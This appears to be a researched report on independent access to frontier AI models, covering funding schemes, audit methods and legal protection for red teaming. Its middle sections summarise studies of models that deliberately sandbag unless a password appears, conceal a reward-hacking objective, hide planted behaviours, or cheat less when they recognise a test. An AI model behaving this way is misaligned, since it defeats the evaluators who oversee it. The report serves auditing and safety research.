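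The agency's report of November 16, 2026, recommends making CalCompute a publicly owned system on which independent researchers could test advanced models and safety measures. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verifiers. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, supports this but told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities needed. If legislators fund the cluster, safety researchers will have to compete with many other users for time on it.

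### Why a computing fund might also buy access to models

Anderljung and colleagues had calculated the cost of the GPT-3 bias study as part of an argument about how to design NAIRR. Google's PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million to train, and they expected its successors to cost more, so a public fund could not help many academics build leading models. Studying a finished model was far cheaper. For about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher, a fund could give $500 to each of some 19,000 American doctoral students in AI, five times the upper estimate for the bias study.

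Anderljung and colleagues predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models behind APIs, to make money from them and to prevent misuse. Computing time would not be enough to study such models, because even a researcher with unlimited time on a public supercomputer cannot run a model whose weights stay on a company's servers.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommended that NAIRR let researchers spend their computing budgets on models that other organisations host. They also wanted NAIRR to build a common platform for fine-tuning, interpretability research and comparisons between models. Most models would be easy to use, while those with a high potential for misuse would require a separate application, and NAIRR would watch for suspicious activity. NAIRR could begin with models built by academics and later bring in companies, perhaps by paying them. They expected that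 persuading developers to take part would be the hardest step.

The pilot has carried out part of this plan, since credits from OpenAI and Microsoft let academics use closed models through a public programme. But the credits are for the companies' commercial services, which do not offer the access to internals that Anderljung and colleagues wanted the platform to support. The companies' contributions were also voluntary, and Anthropic's choice of climate research shows how little such a scheme can do to direct access towards safety.

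Two developments since 2022 complicate the argument. First, agents are expensive to test. The 200-step run in the example above processes about 50 times as many tokens as the whole GPT-3 study, so $500 per student would not pay for much testing, although testing a model is still much cheaper than training one. Second, some developers now publish the weights of their best models. A public fund may therefore need to pay for both credits, which let researchers study the leading closed models from the outside, and computing time, which lets them study open models from the inside.

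Even a fund that pays for both cannot buy access to a closed model's activations if no developer sells it. A fund as large as the one the task force proposed might have enough bargaining power to persuade developers to sell it, though one that relies on donated credits probably does not.

### Grants from companies, governments and foundations

In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they left the awards to an independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then.

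In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million in the second round, an average of over $450,000 each. The fund had invited proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. Applicants waited a long time in a field where a new model can replace the one they planned to test. The fund has paid out two rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it reserves the rest of its money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

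Private philanthropic grants can be much larger. Redwood Research's $36 million grant is more than three times the AI Safety Fund's initial budget for all its recipients. The grant also funds an organisation rather than one project, so Redwood can keep staff between studies and change its plans when a new model comes out.

Britain's AI Security Institute began with 20 grants of up to £200,000, announced in its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, with £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the institute's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This rule addresses the objection that subsidies replace money someone else would have spent, although officials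 have little way of checking an applicant's claim.

The institute's largest programme is the Alignment Project, which it runs with governments, companies and foundations. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 projects. The success rate was therefore below 7.5%, and the average award was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

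Recipients could get between £50,000 and £1 million, and some could also get computing time, API credits and advice from the institute's researchers. At the launch, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available. The project accepted start-ups and independent teams as well as universities and nonprofits.

The UK AI Security Institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A team with a grant of £480,000 over two years would receive about £20,000 after each month's work. It would have to cover the first month's salaries from other funds, which is easier for a university than for three researchers without an employer.

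In February the UK AI Security Institute promised another round in the summer of 2026. By August, according to *The Alignment Project*, the institute had closed applications and considered a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned to reapply, or to hire someone for a second project, could no longer count on the summer round.

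The table separates what funders have announced from what is known to have reached researchers.

| Programme | Announced or requested | Known to have reached researchers |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion in the task force's request; $50 million in pledges from Nvidia and Microsoft | Resources of unstated value for about 900 teams and educators |
| CalCompute | A cluster, with no money from the legislature | Nothing |
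| NextGenAI | $50 million from OpenAI | Support for named projects, without amounts |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | More than $5 million in the second round, plus an earlier round |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Awards to at least 60 projects, with payment in arrears |

### Which companies support outsiders

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared how seven developers supported outside safety research. It assessed deep access to models separately from funding or mentoring. Much of the mentoring took place through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

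| Developer | Deep access | Funding or mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access like an employee's for one Redwood researcher | Credits, fellowships, many mentors, and money for new evaluations |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning through its API | Credits, one mentor, and a $10 million grant programme in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of Gemma 3, a model below the frontier | Many mentors |
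| DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu AI | Weights of their frontier models | None found |
| xAI | Weights of Grok-1, a model below the frontier | None found |

The institute found no funding programme at the developers that published the weights of their best models, and the developers that paid or mentored outside researchers kept their best weights private. Researchers could therefore rarely get both funding and white-box access to a frontier model from the same company.

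This comparison lists programmes regardless of their size, so a $1,000 credit appears beside a $10 million grant scheme. "None found" means only that a search turned up nothing. Meta, for example, had offered to collaborate with NAIRR researchers who study its Llama models, and NSF lists that offer as a contribution. Some entries are also dated, since OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service.

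### What the subsidies have achieved

The best figure for output comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which pays engineers and researchers to spend four months on safety projects with mentors from the company. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. It earlier reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The lower figure may not reflect a drop in productivity, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and fellows can produce papers without publishing them.

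Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so their record is evidence that people can do publishable safety research without deep access to closed models. It is weaker evidence that small grants of credits would produce such research, because fellows also receive a salary and regular advice from people who know Anthropic's models well. They work on Anthropic's priorities too, so they are only partly outside researchers.

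Some topics attract more funding than others. Several of the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round concern biological or cyber attacks, and others concern the behaviour and oversight of agents. None of their titles mentions medical advice, persuasion or emotional dependence on chatbots, everyday uses that company and university papers had also neglected. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content, so this partly reflects the call rather than researchers' interests. The Alignment Project funded work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, including a grant to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems. That work needs little or no access to a frontier model, which makes it easier for a funder to support than research on private conversation logs.

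Researchers' location also limits who can benefit. NAIRR serves researchers in the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic give credits only in countries where they offer their services. The recipients in the AI Safety Fund's second round are in North America and Britain. The Alignment Project was open to researchers worldwide, but some of its partners support researchers in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that a Canadian programme had funded four researchers there as part of the coalition. The Alignment Project's applicants came from 42 countries, which shows wide interest but not how widely the awards were spread.

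These figures don't show how much research the subsidies caused, since strong applicants might have found money elsewhere, or whether that research changed how developers build or test their models. Funders could learn more by following the applicants they turned down. The Alignment Project rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, and the best of these were presumably close in quality to the weakest it funded. If many more of the weakest funded projects were later completed than of the best rejected ones, the grants were probably the reason. With perhaps 20 projects in each group, only a large difference would stand out from chance, so several funders would need to combine their records and agree on what to count. Completed studies are easy to count, but developers may not disclose that a study led them to fix a flaw.

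## 2024–2025: experiments on what each level of access reveals

The 2023 interviews showed that researchers wanted more access than developers offered, but not that deeper access would help anyone find more. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that it would. They considered inputs and outputs too weak a basis for strong claims about safety, and publicly known outside audits of the leading models had relied almost entirely on them. They drew on existing research and ran no comparison themselves. Later experiments tested parts of their argument, with mixed results.

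### The argument of January 2024

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model accepts, so they choose the ones they expect to cause trouble. They tend to miss failures that depend on an unlikely input, such as a backdoor, where a hidden trigger switches on bad behaviour. Their choice of inputs also biases the result. A hiring system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

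Black-box methods explain decisions poorly. A tester can change the input and see how the answer changes, but this often fails to identify the real cause. Asking a language model for its reasons is no better, because the reasons it gives often do not match the process that produced the answer. These failures matter in places such as the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.

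Black-box tests also give developers little help in fixing faults. A developer can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. Someone who can examine the parts of the system separately has a better chance of finding its cause.

With white-box access, gradient-guided search usually finds failures far more efficiently than trial and error, and fine-tuning can show whether a dangerous ability is missing or only dormant. Interpretability tools may also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be pandering on that basis. But a capable model's activations almost certainly encode what a user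 has just told it, so this test would seldom clear such a model.

Outside-the-box access saves auditors effort because they can see a developer's internal results and concentrate on what the developer did not test. It also exposes faults in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

The main objection to such access is that auditors might leak a model or a trade secret. Casper and colleagues proposed three kinds of safeguard. Developers could offer structured access, perhaps with a mock model on which auditors first develop their analyses. Auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and independence rules could bind auditors, as they do in finance. Employees may pose a greater risk, since rival companies regularly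 try to recruit them.

This reply showed that developers could reduce the risk, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to make an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. They also warned that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in a model, so auditors should always disclose what access they had.

### How many answers a tester needs

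If each answer has a probability *p* of showing some behaviour, a tester who collects *n* independent answers has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*. The table assumes answers of 500 tokens and uses the price from the earlier example of an agent's costs, $25 per million output tokens.

| Chance per answer | Answers needed for a 95% chance of one sighting | Cost of writing them |
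|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 99 | $1.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $3,745 |

The last row would use up almost four of the standard $1,000 awards, before the cost of checking some 300,000 answers.

Log-probabilities can replace this sampling when the tester is interested in one specific answer. The chance of the whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An answer whose four tokens have chances of 2%, 10%, 10% and 5% has a 1 in 100,000 chance overall. A single pass through the model is enough to calculate this, but the interface has to return log-probabilities for text the tester supplies. A list of the five most likely tokens, which was all OpenAI's API showed in 2023, could easily omit a token with a 2% chance.

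*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends log-probabilities for this reason, although they can also reveal details of a model's architecture. Log-probabilities work well on multiple-choice tests, where an evaluator can list every answer.

They work badly when a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, because the tester needs the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings. Suppose a million wordings are equally likely and have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester who thinks of 1,000 of them and adds up their probabilities gets 1 in 100 million, a thousandth of the true figure. Any single long answer also has a tiny probability, even when it is typical of the model. A 200-token answer in which each token has a 90% chance has a probability below one in a billion.

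The probability of an answer is harder to calculate when a model reasons first, because it depends on that reasoning. The tester would have to add up the probabilities across every line of reasoning that could lead to the answer. For open-ended harm, log-probabilities are therefore more useful for finding near misses than for measuring total risk.

### Altering a model to test it

Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but ordinary questions may not show whether the knowledge is gone or merely harder to reach. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of a small open model. Across these versions, the team used eight training methods to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They then tried to recover it with five techniques that only choose inputs and six that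 change the model's weights or activations.

The most successful removal method lowered the model's score on a hazardous-biology test from 70% to 26%, about the score from guessing. The best technique that changed only the input raised the score to 28%, while the best technique that altered the model raised it to 66%. A black-box tester would therefore have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though most of it remained.

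On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two forms of further training recovered at least as much as the best input-only technique. Che and colleagues also used a private input-only test from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. Altering the model did at least as well as this test on 60 of the 65 versions.

Testing altered models is directly relevant to open-weight models, since anyone can change their weights. The case for testing closed models this way is indirect, because their users generally cannot change the weights at will. Engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect, and Che and colleagues propose the same for AI models, because nobody knows what inputs attackers will invent later. Results from altered models modestly improved predictions of how badly a model could fail under input-only techniques. In one comparison, the correlation between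 predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

A cautious estimate can overstate the risk, because knowledge that no input can reach is not a danger as long as the weights stay secret. All 65 versions came from a single model with eight billion parameters, and frontier models may respond differently. Still, these results are the clearest experimental support for the 2024 argument (Casper is an author of both papers).

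### Auditing games

An auditing game imitates a real audit more closely. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit faults in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

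This result fits the case for deeper access, but only one team had to rely on the API, and a different team might have succeeded with the same access. The comparison also combines white-box access (the weights) with outside-the-box access (the training data). A team with both may owe its success to either, so the comparison doesn't help a developer decide which to share.

Marks's game included no harmless models to test for false alarms. Later the same year, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied models that deliberately do worse in tests than they could, which might lead evaluators to overlook a dangerous ability. Of the five models the attacking team prepared, two underperformed unless a password appeared in the input. The other three performed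 normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the investigators.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. They then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training led them to the underperformer they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

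Training on a single correct worked answer from the same test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not they suspect deliberate underperformance. Outside evaluators would need fine-tuning access to do the same.

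Comparing the two phases does not cleanly measure what that access added, because the same people studied the same models in both and had more experience by the second. The game had only one team of investigators, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. The attackers designed the models to deceive, so accidental flaws may be easier to find.

### Access and the skill to use it

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator to get around the shortage of human teams. They trained 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Most models rarely disclosed their behaviour when asked. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation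 counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| One of three extra controls over how the model writes text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same controls, plus a second AI model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty was especially harmful because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

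The result counts against any simple rule that deeper access leads to better audits, but it does not show that an ordinary commercial interface is enough. The three extra controls let the investigator write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or have it continue raw text. A developer can offer black-box access without these controls, and Anthropic's API rejects requests that supply the opening words of an answer on Claude Fable 5.2.

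Much of the difference between tools came from how well the agent used them. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. One model faked solutions to programming problems. A white-box tool gave the agent a strong clue by showing that concepts related to the format of such problems were active inside the model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from one in 16 to eight in 16.

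The study is good evidence that weak investigators gain little from raw access to internals. A more capable agent or a human expert might get more out of the white-box tools, but how much more is still unclear. Planted behaviours could also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, since narrow training tends to leave recognisable traces in a model.

### When more data can replace access

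In three tasks, Goyal and colleagues varied three resources at once: the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the detector, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. For the second and third tasks, they measured success as the probability that the detector gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random good one. A probability of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

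| Task | What deeper access added | What more queries added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | The error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | The error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with a large enough detector |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | The score rose from 0.50 by about 0.19 on average | Little beyond about 100 queries |
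| Detect lies by language models | The layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | About 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

The first task concerns only the model's outputs, so seeing more of them helps more than looking inside. In the second, the dishonest developer chooses a plausible false response, and no quantity of outputs exposed it. For the lie detectors, both kinds of access helped. On average, they scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 they scored with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Combining the larger set of conversations with access to a hidden layer raised the score to 0.98. With one of the four language models, enough additional data made up for the missing layers.

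Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. An auditor who cannot get a model's activations might negotiate for more queries instead, but the extra queries would be nearly as useful as activations for some tasks and worthless for others.

The lie detectors scored high only on the type of lie they were trained on. On new types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and on one type the score was close to chance. More access sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor of a frontier model will rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter most. The first two tasks also used very small models, and none of the three tasks tested fine-tuning or access to training data.

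### Models that recognise tests

Every black-box safety test relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to near American levels within a few months.

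A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a black-box tester may be able to read that. But a model can also recognize a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of test recognition in the activations of every model it covered, and these signs did not always match what the models wrote. Detection was far from perfect, with best scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Still, a tester with access to activations can look for unstated recognition, try to weaken it, and see whether the model then acts differently.

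Anthropic has used such methods on its own models. It found internal signs linking awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders without access to the models' activations cannot repeat the measurement or estimate the effect themselves.

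One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task and was done over a couple of days, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

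The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, and correct and false descriptions changed it in opposite directions.

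Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models are always less safe in use than in tests. They need to find out how a particular model interprets a particular test, which its activations may help reveal. To measure the resulting error, they also need records of real use, which white-box access does not include. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because OpenAI has records of what its agents do for customers.

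## 2024–2025: legal protection and fair selection for independent researchers

Some safety research needs no special access. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask a public chatbot how to make a weapon and record whether it answers. But the developer's usage policy forbids such requests, and the terms of service make that policy part of a contract, which a researcher breaks by testing the safeguards. The developer's monitoring software also can't easily distinguish the researcher from a criminal. The developer may close the account or, in principle, sue.

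### What researchers risk

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. All but Cohere prohibited common methods such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

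Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check how serious the cases were. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's images could closely copy existing films and artwork. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refund, costing him hundreds of dollars, and blocked bank cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

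Research that never happened is harder to document. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for such testing, quoted a paper on jailbreaks that was limited to "a small experiment" because repeated attempts might lead to an account suspension. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who chose milder attacks, worked on text instead of images, or told only close contacts about their most sensitive findings. Many studied Meta's Llama because they could run it on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. These accounts come from informal conversations and, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, leave out people who gave up the field.

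Researchers face a less certain risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person with legitimate access to information does not break the law by using that information for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a researcher who gets forbidden answers from an ordinary account has arguably broken only a contract. NTIA observed in its March 2024 report on access that *Van Buren* and other cases had not fully dispelled researchers' fears. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but a study of racial bias or sexual images may not count as security research.

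Most of the lawsuits and legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from software security and social media. The closest AI example is OpenAI's allegation, in response to the *New York Times* copyright suit, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. For researchers testing chatbots, the risk of losing their accounts was better documented than the risk of legal action.

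### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer a safe harbour to researchers who study a model in good faith and follow stated rules. Developers would make a legal promise not to sue these researchers and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts.

Under the legal promise, a developer would treat the research as authorised access, give up copyright claims over bypassed safeguards, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical promise, which covers accounts, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, would not block a study because it might hurt the company, and would restore accounts it had suspended wrongly.

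In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting the service, and would stop testing if they came across other people's data.

Some developers already offered a safe harbour, but it mostly covered research on traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Longpre and colleagues wanted it to cover research on everything the usage policy prohibits, from hate speech to misinformation. They also objected that Anthropic and Meta reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company could then withdraw its protection after seeing an embarrassing result.

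No company can promise immunity from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images whatever the purpose, so researchers who test for them would also need legal protection granted by the government.

### Who would vet the researchers

The paper proposes two ways to distinguish researchers from attackers. In one, universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource approve people in advance. Each organisation gets its own API key, shares it with researchers it trusts, and is responsible for any misuse traced to that key. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar intermediary for Meta's social media data.

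In the other, researchers fill in a form with their affiliation, topics and timetable before they begin, and the developer consults it only if its software flags the account. Suppose a doctoral student registers a three-month study of whether a chatbot gives self-harm instructions in Swahili, and the software flags the account in the second month. The developer would check whether the student belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden requests match the plan, and whether the student has published any flaw too early. If the student has been requesting malware, the account fails the second test and the developer can suspend it. Even if the account passes all three tests, a developer that still has doubts can suspend it and contact the student's supervisor. The student could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within perhaps 30 days.

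The first test favours people with institutions behind them. An artist working alone, as in the paper's own main example, might well fail it.

### Would attackers claim protection too?

Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would protect only people who followed the rules, and that anyone relying on it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had done so. A fraudster who never reported a flaw could not show this, and anything already illegal would stay illegal.

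That answer works better for lawsuits than for accounts, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut someone off. Suppose its software flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 50 of them belong to researchers. If 1% of the other users claim to be researchers, the developer must separate 50 true claims from about 100 false ones, while some of the false claimants carry on. Registration makes this sorting manageable, since an unregistered account gets no exemption, but it would not stop a dishonest person at a recognised university. The paper acknowledges that others may weigh these risks differently and calls for more empirical study.

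In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by some of the people who wrote the letter. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in January, in response to a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. They also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research and received no reply.

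### The copyright decision of October 2024

Researchers also asked the government for legal protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software, but the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. He warned that such bias could "perpetuate or even exacerbate systemic issues" involving race and gender, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters asked the office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

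Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, although she considered the research important. According to the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the obstacle to the research was "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" rather than section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed her advice. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* noted that NTIA had taken a different view of the petition. Afterwards, NTIA agreed with the Librarian that section 1201 was "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies and joined the call for a response from the whole government.

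The refusal did settle some legal questions in researchers' favour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers do not violate section 1201 merely by jailbreaking a model, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on the number of requests. One of its two writers, Harley Geiger, coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification. Breaking encryption to study a model's bias probably remains illegal, and the decision did not interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

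A researcher banned by a developer can therefore open a second account without violating section 1201, but the developer can close that one too. The decision strengthens the case for the technical promise in particular, because a change in copyright law cannot stop a company from enforcing its own terms. Companies could make that promise voluntarily, or Congress could require it. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested adding a safe harbour for generative AI research to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

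### Who chooses the researchers

A safe harbour protects people who can already use a model, but it does not help those who need credits, early versions or internal documents, which developers provide at their discretion. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied how six developers provided these. They work at the consultancy AWO, and the Mozilla Foundation supported the study. They interviewed outside researchers and read company policies, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated the company information that August. They do not say how many people they interviewed, and they cite documents for nearly every finding, so the study is stronger on company policies than on researchers' experiences.

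| Developer | Had suspended researchers | Appeals process | Legal promise for security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Unclear | Partial: the company judges good faith |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Midjourney | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cohere | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but it allows attacks that testers report |

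The first column relies on the cases that Longpre and colleagues collected. Harrington and Vermeulen could not confirm Midjourney's appeals process, and they found no clear legal promise for safety research at any of the six, including OpenAI, despite the wording it added in January. They also thought developers enforced their rules fairly rarely, which suggests uncertainty deters more research than suspension does.

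Their main conclusion is that developers act as gatekeepers. Application forms reasonably ask for a research plan and a profile of the researcher, but the answers also let a company pass over work that is commercially awkward or outside its priorities. OpenAI gave about 50 outsiders early access to GPT-4 and admitted that its choice favoured English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. It later advertised publicly for a more varied group. Inflection recruited experts in bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. None of this proves that a company has rejected a study for fear of the result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because companies seldom explain rejections.

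Developers can suspend their usual rules. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied interfaces that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts and allowed a high volume of requests. Some 2,244 people took part, on secure laptops and under rules for disclosing flaws. The event showed that a technical safe harbour can work for a few days under supervision, but keeping one open all year for people at home is harder.

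### An independent body to decide

Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that an independent body vet and choose the researchers, distribute credits and authorise deeper access, for instance through a separate research interface. They warned that a company might offer a slightly different model through that interface, so anyone testing the safety of a public product should use the public version. The body should also be able to approve continuous monitoring, because many harms cannot be captured in a single project.

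In the mildest version, which Stanford researchers proposed in 2022, a review board assesses applications and makes recommendations, but the developer decides. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that voluntary arrangements would be enough. Five companies had agreed in 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before release, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later released new models without giving it access, so university teams had little reason to expect better treatment under a similar agreement.

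Their legal model was Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers who want a platform's data to study risks to society apply to a regulator, which vets them and may take advice from an independent body. Unlike the developer in the Stanford scheme, which could refuse for any reason, the platform can refuse only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information.

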